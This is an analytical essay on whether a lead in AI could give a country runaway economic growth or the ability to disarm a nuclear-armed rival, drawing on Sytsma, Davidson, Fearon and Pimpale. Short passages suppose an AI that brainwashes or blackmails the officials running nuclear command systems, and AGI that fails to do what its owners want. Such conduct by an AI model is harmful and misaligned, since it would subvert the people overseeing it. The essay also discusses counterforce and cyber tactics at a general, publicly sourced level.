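A country can catch up in AI models within months and still fall further behind economically. When DeepSeek came close to the best American models in January 2025, China still had fewer data centres than America. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of RAND asks when a lead in using AI and building its hardware would fade, as Britain's lead in machinery did, and when it would keep growing. Tom Davidson of Forethought asks whether the leader could end up producing nearly everything in the world.

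### How a lead feeds itself

Sytsma imagines two blocs, a leader and a follower, with AI that can do any job a person can. He tracks four gaps between them:

- technology, or how good each side's AI is
- deployment, or how much each side's economy uses it
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power to run it
- capital, meaning everything else a country invests in, such as factories and roads

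He measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is 30% of the capital gap plus 70% of the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

Each gap tends to widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, so a technology gap widens the deployment gap at a rate Sytsma calls ρ. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, so a deployment gap widens the technology gap at a rate β. Better AI and wider use both raise the leader's income, and the leader spends some of the extra income on hardware, at a rate μ.

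Meanwhile the follower copies and invests, which closes the gaps. Sytsma writes the closing rates as λx for technology, λz for deployment and λh for hardware, and gives them negative values when a gap is closing. With λx at −0.14, for example, a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. Once the head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations decide what happens to the lead:

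- yearly change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Suppose the technology gap is 1. It pushes the deployment gap up until that gap closes as fast as it opens, which happens when it reaches ρ ÷ λz (leaving out the minus signs). A deployment gap of that size adds β × ρ ÷ λz a year to the technology gap, while copying by the follower takes away λx. The lead grows if the first amount is larger, that is, if

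β × ρ > λx × λz

A lead also grows if λx is more than trivially positive. If β and ρ are positive too, any positive λx is enough. A positive λx means the technology gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

### Three cases, with and without enough hardware

In the model, hardware becomes scarce once the leader wants to extend its lead in deployment beyond its lead in hardware. After that, the leader learns only from the AI it has the chips and power to run, and it must spend income on hardware to run more. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead then grows when β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). Sytsma's report gives example values for several possible futures, three of which don't assume an intelligence explosion.

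| Case | Plentiful hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: lead shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: lead shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: lead grows | 0.01 against 0.015: lead shrinks |
| Flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: lead grows | 0.09 against 0.02: lead grows |

In the scaling-wall case, AI stops improving much and followers catch up quickly. In the flywheel case, use and quality reinforce each other so strongly that the lead grows even though the follower closes each gap at 20% a year. The flywheel gap would double about once a year with plentiful hardware, but only about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. Because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, each doubling squares that ratio, so a ratio of 2 would become 4, then 16, then 256.

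In the stable-gap case, the gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. The leader's advantage would double about every five years if hardware were unlimited, but scarcity makes it halve about every 32 years instead. That is so slow that the follower would notice little improvement in its position for two decades.

A small change in policy can make the lead in this case self-reinforcing. The μ of 0.05 corresponds roughly to investing an extra 5% of national output in AI infrastructure each year. Raising that to 7% would be enough, but the lead would then take about 80 years to double. A lead can therefore be self-reinforcing in the mathematical sense but grow too slowly to matter much to anyone now alive. Sytsma therefore counts extreme leads separately, defining them as those that reach a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. To open that gap from equality, the leader would have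 to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let capital adjust quickly or slowly.

In every setting, the lead faded in 20% to 24% of the runs. The share that reached a hundredfold gap ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast capital. A longer head start made such gaps more common. In the remaining runs the lead kept growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

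Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the other 82, the leader reached it by spending its extra income on hardware, and in two through the flywheel of use and quality alone. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to that gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

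These results are shares of Sytsma's random draws, so they don't show a 50% chance that a lead becomes overwhelming. He drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is above zero, so about 62% of the runs started from the assumption that progress is self-reinforcing. If he had drawn from −0.50 to 0.30, about 38% would have.

The published counts allow a rough correction. About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5% and 6% of the others. If self-reinforcing progress has a one-in-ten chance, the chance of a hundredfold gap is therefore about 13%, compared with 78% if it is certain. The estimate depends mostly on how likely the reader already thinks an intelligence explosion is. The simulations are more informative about what happens without one, where more than half of the runs converged and most of the rest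 produced small leads.

These corrected figures also depend on other guesses, including the values of β and ρ. Sytsma drew both evenly between 0 and 1, and admits that neither has an empirical precedent. At the average closing rates, about 85% of the possible pairs of values would make a lead grow if hardware were plentiful, so his ranges favour growing leads even without an intelligence explosion.

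The upper limit on λx is also uncertain. It rests on estimates that AI software doubles in effectiveness about every six months and that automated research could make this several times faster. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 40% of the runs would start with self-reinforcing progress. The estimate is also for the speed at which a gap would widen, but the model multiplies λx by the gap that already exists. This makes the model more explosive than the estimate supports once the leader's technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

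### Trying to stop a lead late

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent an extreme gap. He restarted each of these runs from the point when the leader's income reached five times the follower's, with different rates.

One policy, full-stack denial, represents controls on advanced chips combined with limits on the leader's supply chains and data centres. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, makes scarce hardware hold back deployment 40% more strongly, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, ecosystem containment, represents keeping the leader's AI out of other countries through procurement bans and similar rules. Its medium version cuts β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth, and lowers λz by 0.02. For each policy, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

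| Policy | Strength | Extreme gaps avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Extreme gaps avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent an extreme gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Strong containment delayed it by about a month with an intelligence explosion and 1.3 years without one.

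Denial works better without an explosion because it disrupts several of the steps by which income buys hardware and hardware improves AI. During an explosion, the AI improves itself, so those steps matter less. But the poor result during an explosion also reflects how little Sytsma lets the policy do. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, in runs where λx can be as high as 0.5. A policy that stopped the leader's AI from doing research would lower it much more. The encouraging result without an explosion is limited too, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

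Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of extreme gaps if the follower acted early, and far fewer if it waited. It fits the other runs less well, because switching from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30% to 93%, while acting earlier made little difference to how often strong denial succeeded.

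A country with a fifth of its rival's income per person would probably also struggle to impose such controls. The Dutch government can keep ASML's machines out of China because China cannot yet make its own. A leader with five times the follower's income and better AI would have had years to replace whatever the follower still controlled.

### Bottlenecks

Apart from the intelligence explosion, Sytsma's most important assumption is that AI can replace any worker, so a shortage of nurses or electricians never holds the leader back in the model. Real production depends on many tasks, and the slowest can limit the whole. If AI instantly did nine-tenths of the work of building a power station, and the rest took as long as before, the station would be built ten times faster. Better AI could not speed up construction further unless it also sped up the remaining tenth.

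An appendix to the report relaxes the assumption that AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, using a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between them can vary. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and below 1 when each depends heavily on the other. Sytsma finds that imperfect substitution need not prevent a decisive economic advantage, because AI contributes more fully to output as countries use more of it.

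That holds when the elasticity is above 1. The appendix does not work through lower values, which change the answer. At an elasticity of 0.5, a country whose AI could do ten times as much work as its people would have 0.91 units of effective labour per person, and a country with ten times that much AI would have 0.99. The leader's tenfold advantage in AI would give it 9% more effective labour. If AI and people were perfect substitutes, it would have about nine times as much (101 units against 11). If some human work remains essential, the leader reaches the bottleneck first and the follower then catches up.

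Sytsma's earlier paper *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) also suggests that an extreme gap would require nearly complete automation. It compares economies that use AI agents as researchers with economies that use AI only as a tool. The first group gained 25 percentage points or more of yearly growth by 2045 only where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and gained less otherwise. A hundredfold gap in 20 years would require a growth advantage of about 25 percentage points for the whole period.

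Bottlenecks may be temporary, because a country with AGI and good robots could use them to do whatever tasks were slowing its growth. The tasks most likely to still need people are physical ones and those for which customers or the law require a person. Much of the disagreement between most economists and people who expect explosive growth is about whether these tasks would limit growth to 5% a year or 50%.

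### Trade, copying and control in the model

In Sytsma's model, the two blocs are nearly separate economies. In reality the leader would sell AI services and machines to the follower, which would make the follower richer and show its engineers what is possible. Trade could also slow the follower, as Sytsma notes, by reducing its incentive to develop its own technology. The model includes no other countries, so the follower cannot make up for its smaller size by joining with allies.

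Sytsma's model also keeps the closing rates the same however large the gap becomes, though a follower that is far behind usually has more to copy. He says that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, many of the leads that grow without limit in his model would settle at a large but finite size. That assumption is probably more realistic for leads that grow through ordinary investment, but less clearly so during an intelligence explosion, when the follower's engineers might not understand the products they were trying to copy.

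Finally, Sytsma assumes that AGI reliably does what its owners want. If it did not, an accident could force the leader to shut down much of its AI, which would close the gap faster than any mechanism in the model.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

In Sytsma's model, one side pulls ahead because it has better AI, uses more of it or has more hardware to run it. Davidson argues that after AGI the larger economy could pull ahead even if both sides had the same AI.

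The larger economy could afford more AI workers and robots, and so would grow faster. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect growth to accelerate first through AI directing human workers, then through robot factories that build more robot factories, and later through nanotechnology. They think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

Davidson illustrates the effect with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets the pace of growth. An economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts at size 1, initially growing by 3% a year, and another starts at size 1.5, initially growing by 4.5%. The larger economy is 1.9 times the size of the smaller after 10 years and six times after 20. Its size becomes infinite after about 22 years, so the equation can describe only a period of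 acceleration.

He makes the same point with an example that doesn't involve infinity. An economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead of it at 3% growth. If both follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the gap in output widens as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

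However, countries that trade with one another can grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind. He notes that Britain increased its share about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If America's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would have about 72% of the total.

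The British comparison is a weak basis for this number. Britain started with a small share of the world economy, and a small share is easier to multiply by eight than a large one. Britain's rise also took generations, during which other countries copied its machines and eventually overtook it.

A leader would also depend on trade, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML, which makes chip machines, knows before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. He thinks a leader might either withdraw from trade gradually or accept that loss, since an economy doubling every year would recover in about 19 months. But the lack of chip machines would be one of the main obstacles to growing that fast. Suppliers like ASML could also refuse to deal with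 the leader, wait for the follower to develop comparable AI, and work with the follower instead.

### Whether others could copy fast enough

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company with AGI would earn the most by working with them. It might use its AI to show workers in Germany how to turn a car factory into a robot factory, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson thinks preventing this would take a large effort because it would mean stopping American companies from making very profitable sales.

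A commenter on Forethought's essay doubted that copying would be fast enough to matter. If AI sped up China's technological progress a hundredfold, the commenter argued, American engineers reverse-engineering a Chinese product would still work at human speed, and the product would be obsolete by the time they had reproduced it. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying a product should be easier than inventing it because the copier starts with more clues. The commenter answered that during an intelligence explosion, AI six months behind might do research only a hundredth as fast. Davidson granted that copying might then be too slow, but expected followers to get comparable AI once easy improvements ran out.

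So the disagreement is largely about how much the leader could build before that happened. Davidson estimates that factories and machines would take about a year to double just after AGI, though more advanced AI might shorten this. The commenter thinks the software and industrial explosions would overlap, so a six-month lead might be enough. It is hard to choose between them because nobody has built a self-reproducing robot factory. But the commenter's scenario depends on several things going fast at once, including mining, construction and the manufacture of new kinds of equipment. Davidson's slower estimate seems safer to plan around for a first wave of robots.

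A group of countries might also hesitate to leave the others behind because some of its own members could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding promises might hold the group together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

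A country that had outgrown all the others might still lose its lead, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Davidson thinks it could prevent this by taking resources nobody owns, above all the Sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of those resources, but that would make its temporary share permanent. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and the lead wouldn't be permanent without it.

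### If China were ahead

Sytsma assumes that the leader starts ahead in all three of technology, deployment and hardware. China would more likely be ahead in some and behind in others, and the model's results differ greatly depending on which.

Suppose China had the best models but far fewer chips. Sytsma does not run this case, but his equations can describe it. In the study Anthropic cites, tighter export controls leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China, which implies a hardware gap of about −2.4 from China's side. China would have little hardware to run its better AI on, so America would learn more from use. With the rates from the stable-gap case, a Chinese technology lead of 50% would disappear in under a year. To keep its lead, a Chinese laboratory with a better method would have to turn it into chips very quickly, or use it to start an intelligence explosion that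 needed few chips.

China's prospects look better if it leads in using AI and building infrastructure. Sytsma argues in a summary that this could give China an advantage even without the best models, so chip controls might be necessary but not sufficient. China already invests about 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share, so its government could plausibly direct several percent of output into data centres and power plants.

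But his simulations make this route look less alarming than his summary does. Without an intelligence explosion, few leads became extreme, and those that did usually took well over a decade. Denial also worked best against these leads. Washington, though, can deny China only what China has to import. The model combines chips and electricity into a single measure of hardware, although a country might be short of one and have plenty of the other. Foreign suppliers can hold China back if chips are the limit, but China is more likely to have the hardware advantage if the limit is electricity and construction.

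Davidson's argument requires China to reach half of world output. It has about 20% now, so its economy would have to double twice while the rest of the world's stood still. Forethought calculates that three doublings relative to everyone else would bring it to two-thirds. Davidson estimates one doubling a year, so reaching half would take a two-year lead in AI. A seven-month lead, like the one America has had recently, would raise China's share only to about 27%. The commenter's six-month lead would be enough if the economy doubled every three months.

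China would also face a larger bloc. The United States and its allies produce more than half of the world's output, and those allies include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. If the world split into two trading groups with similar AI, the American one would have the advantage by Davidson's reasoning. China would need to hold a lead in AI long enough to overcome its smaller starting size, or draw away some of America's partners.

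In other ways the argument applies better to China than to the United States. China does so much manufacturing at home that, if it led in AI, it would have less need to build its robots in other countries' factories. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) lists electric vehicles, clean energy, telecommunications and commercial drones among the industries in which Chinese firms are globally competitive or dominant, though foreign firms still lead in industrial robots. Beijing could also order its companies not to sell key technologies abroad. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could come to dominate industry even if they lost the race to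 AGI.

Beijing would face a trade-off between using that advantage to outgrow the world and using it to gain influence. It would have to keep its best AI and robots at home to outgrow the world, but gaining influence through cheap models and equipment would mean selling them abroad, where buyers could learn from them and use them to grow. It could try to sell older versions and keep the newest, but that would work only while the older versions were still better than anything American companies offered.

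## Whether a lead could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States could not invade North Korea without risking the destruction of Seoul or Tokyo, and perhaps of an American city. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their annual count for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, estimate that North Korea has about 60 warheads. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon uses North Korea's example to argue that a country that small needed a powerful ally to hold off a great power before 1945, but now needs only a modest nuclear force that would survive an attack.

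If that also holds against a country with much better AI, China could outgrow the United States many times over and still be unable to conquer it. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment think deterrence will probably survive. They said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that whether it does will shape "both the risks and the stakes" of competition in AI. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if AI let one country disarm all the others, that country could demand tribute or annex territory, but it is unsure that AI could do this.

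### What China would have to destroy

A second-strike capability depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and could still reach the attacker. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | about 34 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 343 |
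| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 0 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 6 |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 20 |

Many of China's silos may be empty. The US Defense Department says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which have about 320 silos. China also keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles that would carry them. An American strike would therefore have fewer ready weapons to destroy than a Chinese strike would.

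To disarm the United States, China would have to destroy 400 silos, the bombers and every submarine at sea. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* reports that eight to ten American submarines are on patrol at any time. Each carries about 90 warheads on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so a single surviving submarine could destroy most of China's large cities.

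China doesn't have enough warheads to reliably destroy America's missile silos. Planners often assign two warheads to a silo in case one fails, and two for each American silo would take 800, which is more than China's stockpile. Unless China found a way to destroy silos without nuclear weapons, it would have to build several hundred more warheads before it attacked, and Washington would probably notice.

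### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, whatever happens to the others. The chance of destroying two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance of destroying all of them falls to about 37% with 100 launchers and about 2% with 400. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 400, the attacker could miss no more than about one launcher in 3,800 on average.

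These odds protect submarines less, because there are so few of them. An attacker with a 99% chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have about a 90% chance of sinking them all. Submarines are safe because it is so hard to get anywhere near a 99% chance of sinking even one.

The calculation also assumes that launchers survive or fail independently, which would be false if they shared a weakness. If all 400 missiles needed orders from one network, and an attack had a 50% chance of disabling it for long enough, there would be at least a 50% chance that none of those missiles could be used to retaliate. Adding another 400 missiles to the same network would not lower that minimum.

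The attacker's equipment can also fail all at once. If a satellite system works perfectly 99 times out of 100 and fails completely the other time, each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed. But the chance of destroying all 400 is also 99%, instead of the 2% it would be if the failures were independent, and there is a 1% chance that all 400 survive. A government considering an attack would therefore need to know how likely its failures were to happen together, which it could not learn without a war.

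The United States keeps its nuclear missiles in silos, on submarines and on bombers so that they share fewer weaknesses. A method of attack that works against one of the three may be useless against the others.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks most radio waves and absorbs light. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes three technologies that could find or track them, and AI might make all three much cheaper. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, might detect a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres. Satellites would soon lose sight of a submarine, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

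Waves can hide a submarine's wake, which is fainter when the submarine is slow and deep. Clouds block lidar. Aircraft lidars that map the seabed usually reach only some tens of metres even in clear water, so reaching a depth of 200 metres from orbit seems optimistic. AI is very good at finding weak signals in noisy data, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the satellite.

China might do better by having drones wait near the American coast. All 14 submarines sail from two bases, Bangor in Washington State and Kings Bay in Georgia, and the drones could try to follow each one as it left. But they would have to keep up with a nuclear-powered vessel for weeks and report its position without revealing their own. They would also start in waters that the US Navy patrols, and the Navy could hunt them or send out decoys that sound like submarines.

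American submarines could also stay close to home, because their missiles can fly more than 12,000 kilometres. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, where Chinese drones and warships could hardly reach them.

### Silos and mobile launchers

China already knows where the American silos are, but it would have to hit them before the United States launched the missiles inside. A missile from China takes about half an hour to arrive. American satellites would detect the launch, and the president could order the silo missiles launched before the Chinese warheads landed.

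Pimpale suggests that an attacker could shorten the warning time by firing missiles from submarines on low, flat paths, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. AI might also help hackers confuse or delay the warning system. But China's six submarines can carry only 72 missiles, with about one warhead each, so even if every warhead destroyed a silo, 328 American silos would survive. The submarines would also have to come close to the American coast without being heard.

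The United States could respond by preparing to launch faster, though that would raise the risk of firing in response to a false alarm. Or it could accept the loss of the silos and rely on its submarines.

Mobile launchers matter mainly if the United States is the attacker, since it has none. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where a satellite saw it ten minutes earlier, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. More satellites would shrink that area, and AI could search their images much faster than human analysts. China could respond with tunnels, dummy trucks, jamming and unpredictable routes. An AI could not predict a route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, to adapt one of Fearon's examples.

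### Missile defence

An attacker with a good missile defence might not need to destroy every weapon before it could be launched. But if one American submarine survived and fired 90 warheads, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each one would still have about a 60% chance of letting at least one through.

Missile defence has also been too expensive. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the country with the missiles can always afford to build more. He thinks AI could reverse this by automating most of the engineering, and imagines interceptors that cost $100,000.

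That would be a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, but the defender would still have to pay for spares and for shots wasted on decoys. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his own figures. Research and administration account for about 50–70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and assembly. Pimpale thinks parts could also become much cheaper, because a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

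Pimpale would put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most would be out of reach when a missile was launched. If one in twenty were within reach, firing one interceptor at each of 400 missiles would take 8,000 in orbit.

An opponent can also bypass the defence. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, partly because it fears American missile defences. In desperation, a country could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get through every day despite great efforts to stop them.

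### Cyberattack on command systems

A cyberattack might exploit a weakness that all of a rival's launchers share, in which case having more launchers would not protect the rival. AI could search military software for flaws that no human has noticed and attack many systems at once.

Many computers in nuclear command systems are already air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to outside networks. This helps but can fail. Around 2009, the Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap in Iran, probably on a memory stick, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

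Fearon thinks a cyberattack on nuclear forces would also have mostly temporary effects. Cutting communications would leave submarines intact, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired its systems. Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping and paper code tables held only by the sender and receiver. The United States also has aircraft that can pass launch orders to submarines and silos if ground stations fail.

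A frightened government could go further and arrange for its forces to fire even if they lost contact with its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, the "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for handing launch decisions to AI. Such a system would make a cyberattack less useful but an accidental war more likely.

Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run these systems. He says only that if AI could do this to a country's leaders, nuclear weapons might not be among that country's five biggest problems.

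### New weapons

Advanced AI might also invent a weapon nobody has thought of. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang comparing a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Conquistadors, and the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed rival, had no means of destroying Spanish cities.

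The most concrete proposal is Aschenbrenner's idea of mouse-sized drones. AI could steer large numbers of them without radio links. But a battery small enough to fit in one lasts for minutes, so someone would have to carry the drones across the Pacific and release them near their targets. The missiles themselves would be hard to reach, because an American silo has a lid weighing about 100 tons and the submarines are at sea. The drones might attack cables, antennas and crews instead, but guards and sensors could protect these.

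In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy strategic bombers on their airfields. Fearon cites this as evidence that smuggled weapons get through, so a country that has lost its missiles might still be able to strike back. But the attack also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because cheap drones destroyed part of a nuclear force.

Nobody can rule out a weapon that avoids all these limits. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing how a superintelligence would disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics, no policy could protect us. Racing would then make little sense, because we could not trust our own government with such powers. His reply is a good reason not to plan around unlimited powers, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence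 would lack them.

### Whether the defender could keep up

Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how the defender would respond. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says better sensors could find "even the quietest current nuclear submarines", which compares future sensors with today's submarines. Fearon expects the defender to see the danger and change its forces. Pimpale agrees that the defender would try to adapt, but thinks each new silo or submarine might cost it more than the leader would spend to counter it.

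The United States has been slow to build new nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, its next silo-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and that its next class of missile submarine is about 17 months late. The United States could add warheads to its existing missiles faster, since it has about 1,930 in reserve and many of its missiles carry fewer than they could hold. New START, the treaty that limited deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. Adding warheads would not help a launcher survive, but it would let each surviving launcher do more damage. The Navy could also send more submarines to sea in a crisis.

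The United States would also have advanced AI. If China were seven months ahead, American laboratories would match China's current models in seven months, long before China could finish building a satellite network and tens of thousands of interceptors. A Chinese lead of months would probably not be enough to disarm the United States unless cyberattacks worked far better than they ever have. A lead of many years, combined with the self-reproducing factories that Davidson describes, might be enough, and Fearon's countermeasures would then be much less reassuring.

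Improving the odds of a successful disarming strike could be dangerous even if the odds remained poor. Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned attack at such odds, but in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike first.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

America's four years as the only nuclear power suggest that a temporary monopoly on a much better weapon does not easily lead to domination. During those years, Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent bombers to Britain, but he supplied Berlin by air instead of forcing open the roads.

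One reason is that the United States had few bombs, perhaps a few dozen at most in 1947. By 1949 it had around 200, but that May a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in the meantime. The monopoly ended that August, just as the American arsenal was becoming large enough to matter.

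The monopoly did help the United States in other ways. It reassured Western European governments, many of which joined NATO in April 1949. But Truman could not turn a scientific lead into enough bombs and aircraft before the Soviet Union caught up, and a Chinese leader might have the same difficulty with AI.

The comparison understates China's difficulty in one respect, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then and the United States now has thousands. But it may also overstate the difficulty, because advanced AI could help build the weapons it designed, while an atomic bomb could not help build bombers. Truman was also reluctant to start another war, and a different leader with the same arsenal might have been less restrained. One case is not enough to determine how much each of these factors mattered.

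### Cyber operations without disarmament

Even if China could not disarm the United States, it could still use AI to do damage. Hackers could interrupt power supplies, steal military plans, or delay ships and aircraft by corrupting the software that manages fuel and spare parts.

The attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of Mythos Preview make AI hacking a serious concern, although British and American government tests of Kimi K3 suggest that China is still behind in this area. None of this evidence shows that AI could shut down a well-defended military network, let alone a nuclear command system with no connection to the internet.

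A lead in AI would also help with defence, since the same model can find a flaw for an attacker to use or for a programmer to fix. Fearon thinks that if both sides could break into each other's systems, they might become more cautious, because neither could trust its own equipment in a complicated operation. The danger would be greater if one side could remove intruders from its own networks while disabling the other's communications. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic, but says this advantage could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while.

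Nuclear weapons are poor at deterring small cyberattacks. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a major attack on civilian infrastructure, but no president would destroy a city over a two-day power cut. Beijing could keep each attack small enough that it did not expect serious retaliation. Such attacks might give it some influence over American decisions, though repeated attacks could also persuade Americans to spend more on defence and take a harder line.

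### A war over Taiwan

American nuclear weapons protect the United States much better than they protect Taiwan. Fearon compares a crisis between two nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The country that cares more about the outcome may win, even if it has the weaker army. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and Washington has no treaty obligation to defend it, so China might be willing to accept more risk than the United States.

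AI could matter a great deal in the conventional fighting. China's missiles already threaten American ships and bases in the western Pacific. Better targeting could help it disable them early in a war, as Fearon notes, while cyberattacks kept the surviving forces from coordinating. In a war game published in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces stopped the invasion in most versions, but the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers. Given such heavy American losses, China could change the result with far less than a decisive strategic advantage.

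Fearon guesses that advanced AI will favour the defender once both sides have it. An attacker has to move in the open, where better sensors and cheap drones can find it, and an invasion fleet would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of water. He recommends spreading out American missiles and moving them around, as nuclear powers do with their nuclear missiles. This would take time, so a Chinese lead would be most useful soon after China had put it to military use.

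China could also blockade Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy. American ships and aircraft would then have to make the crossing, so better sensors might favour China. The United States would have to decide whether to fire first over an island that was running out of fuel but had not been invaded.

Losing such a war would probably leave American territory, most of the economy and the nuclear forces intact. The United States would lose ships that take years to replace and perhaps its ability to operate freely near China. It would also lose access to Taiwan's chip factories, unless the fighting had already destroyed them. Japan and the Philippines would have reason to doubt that Washington could defend them.

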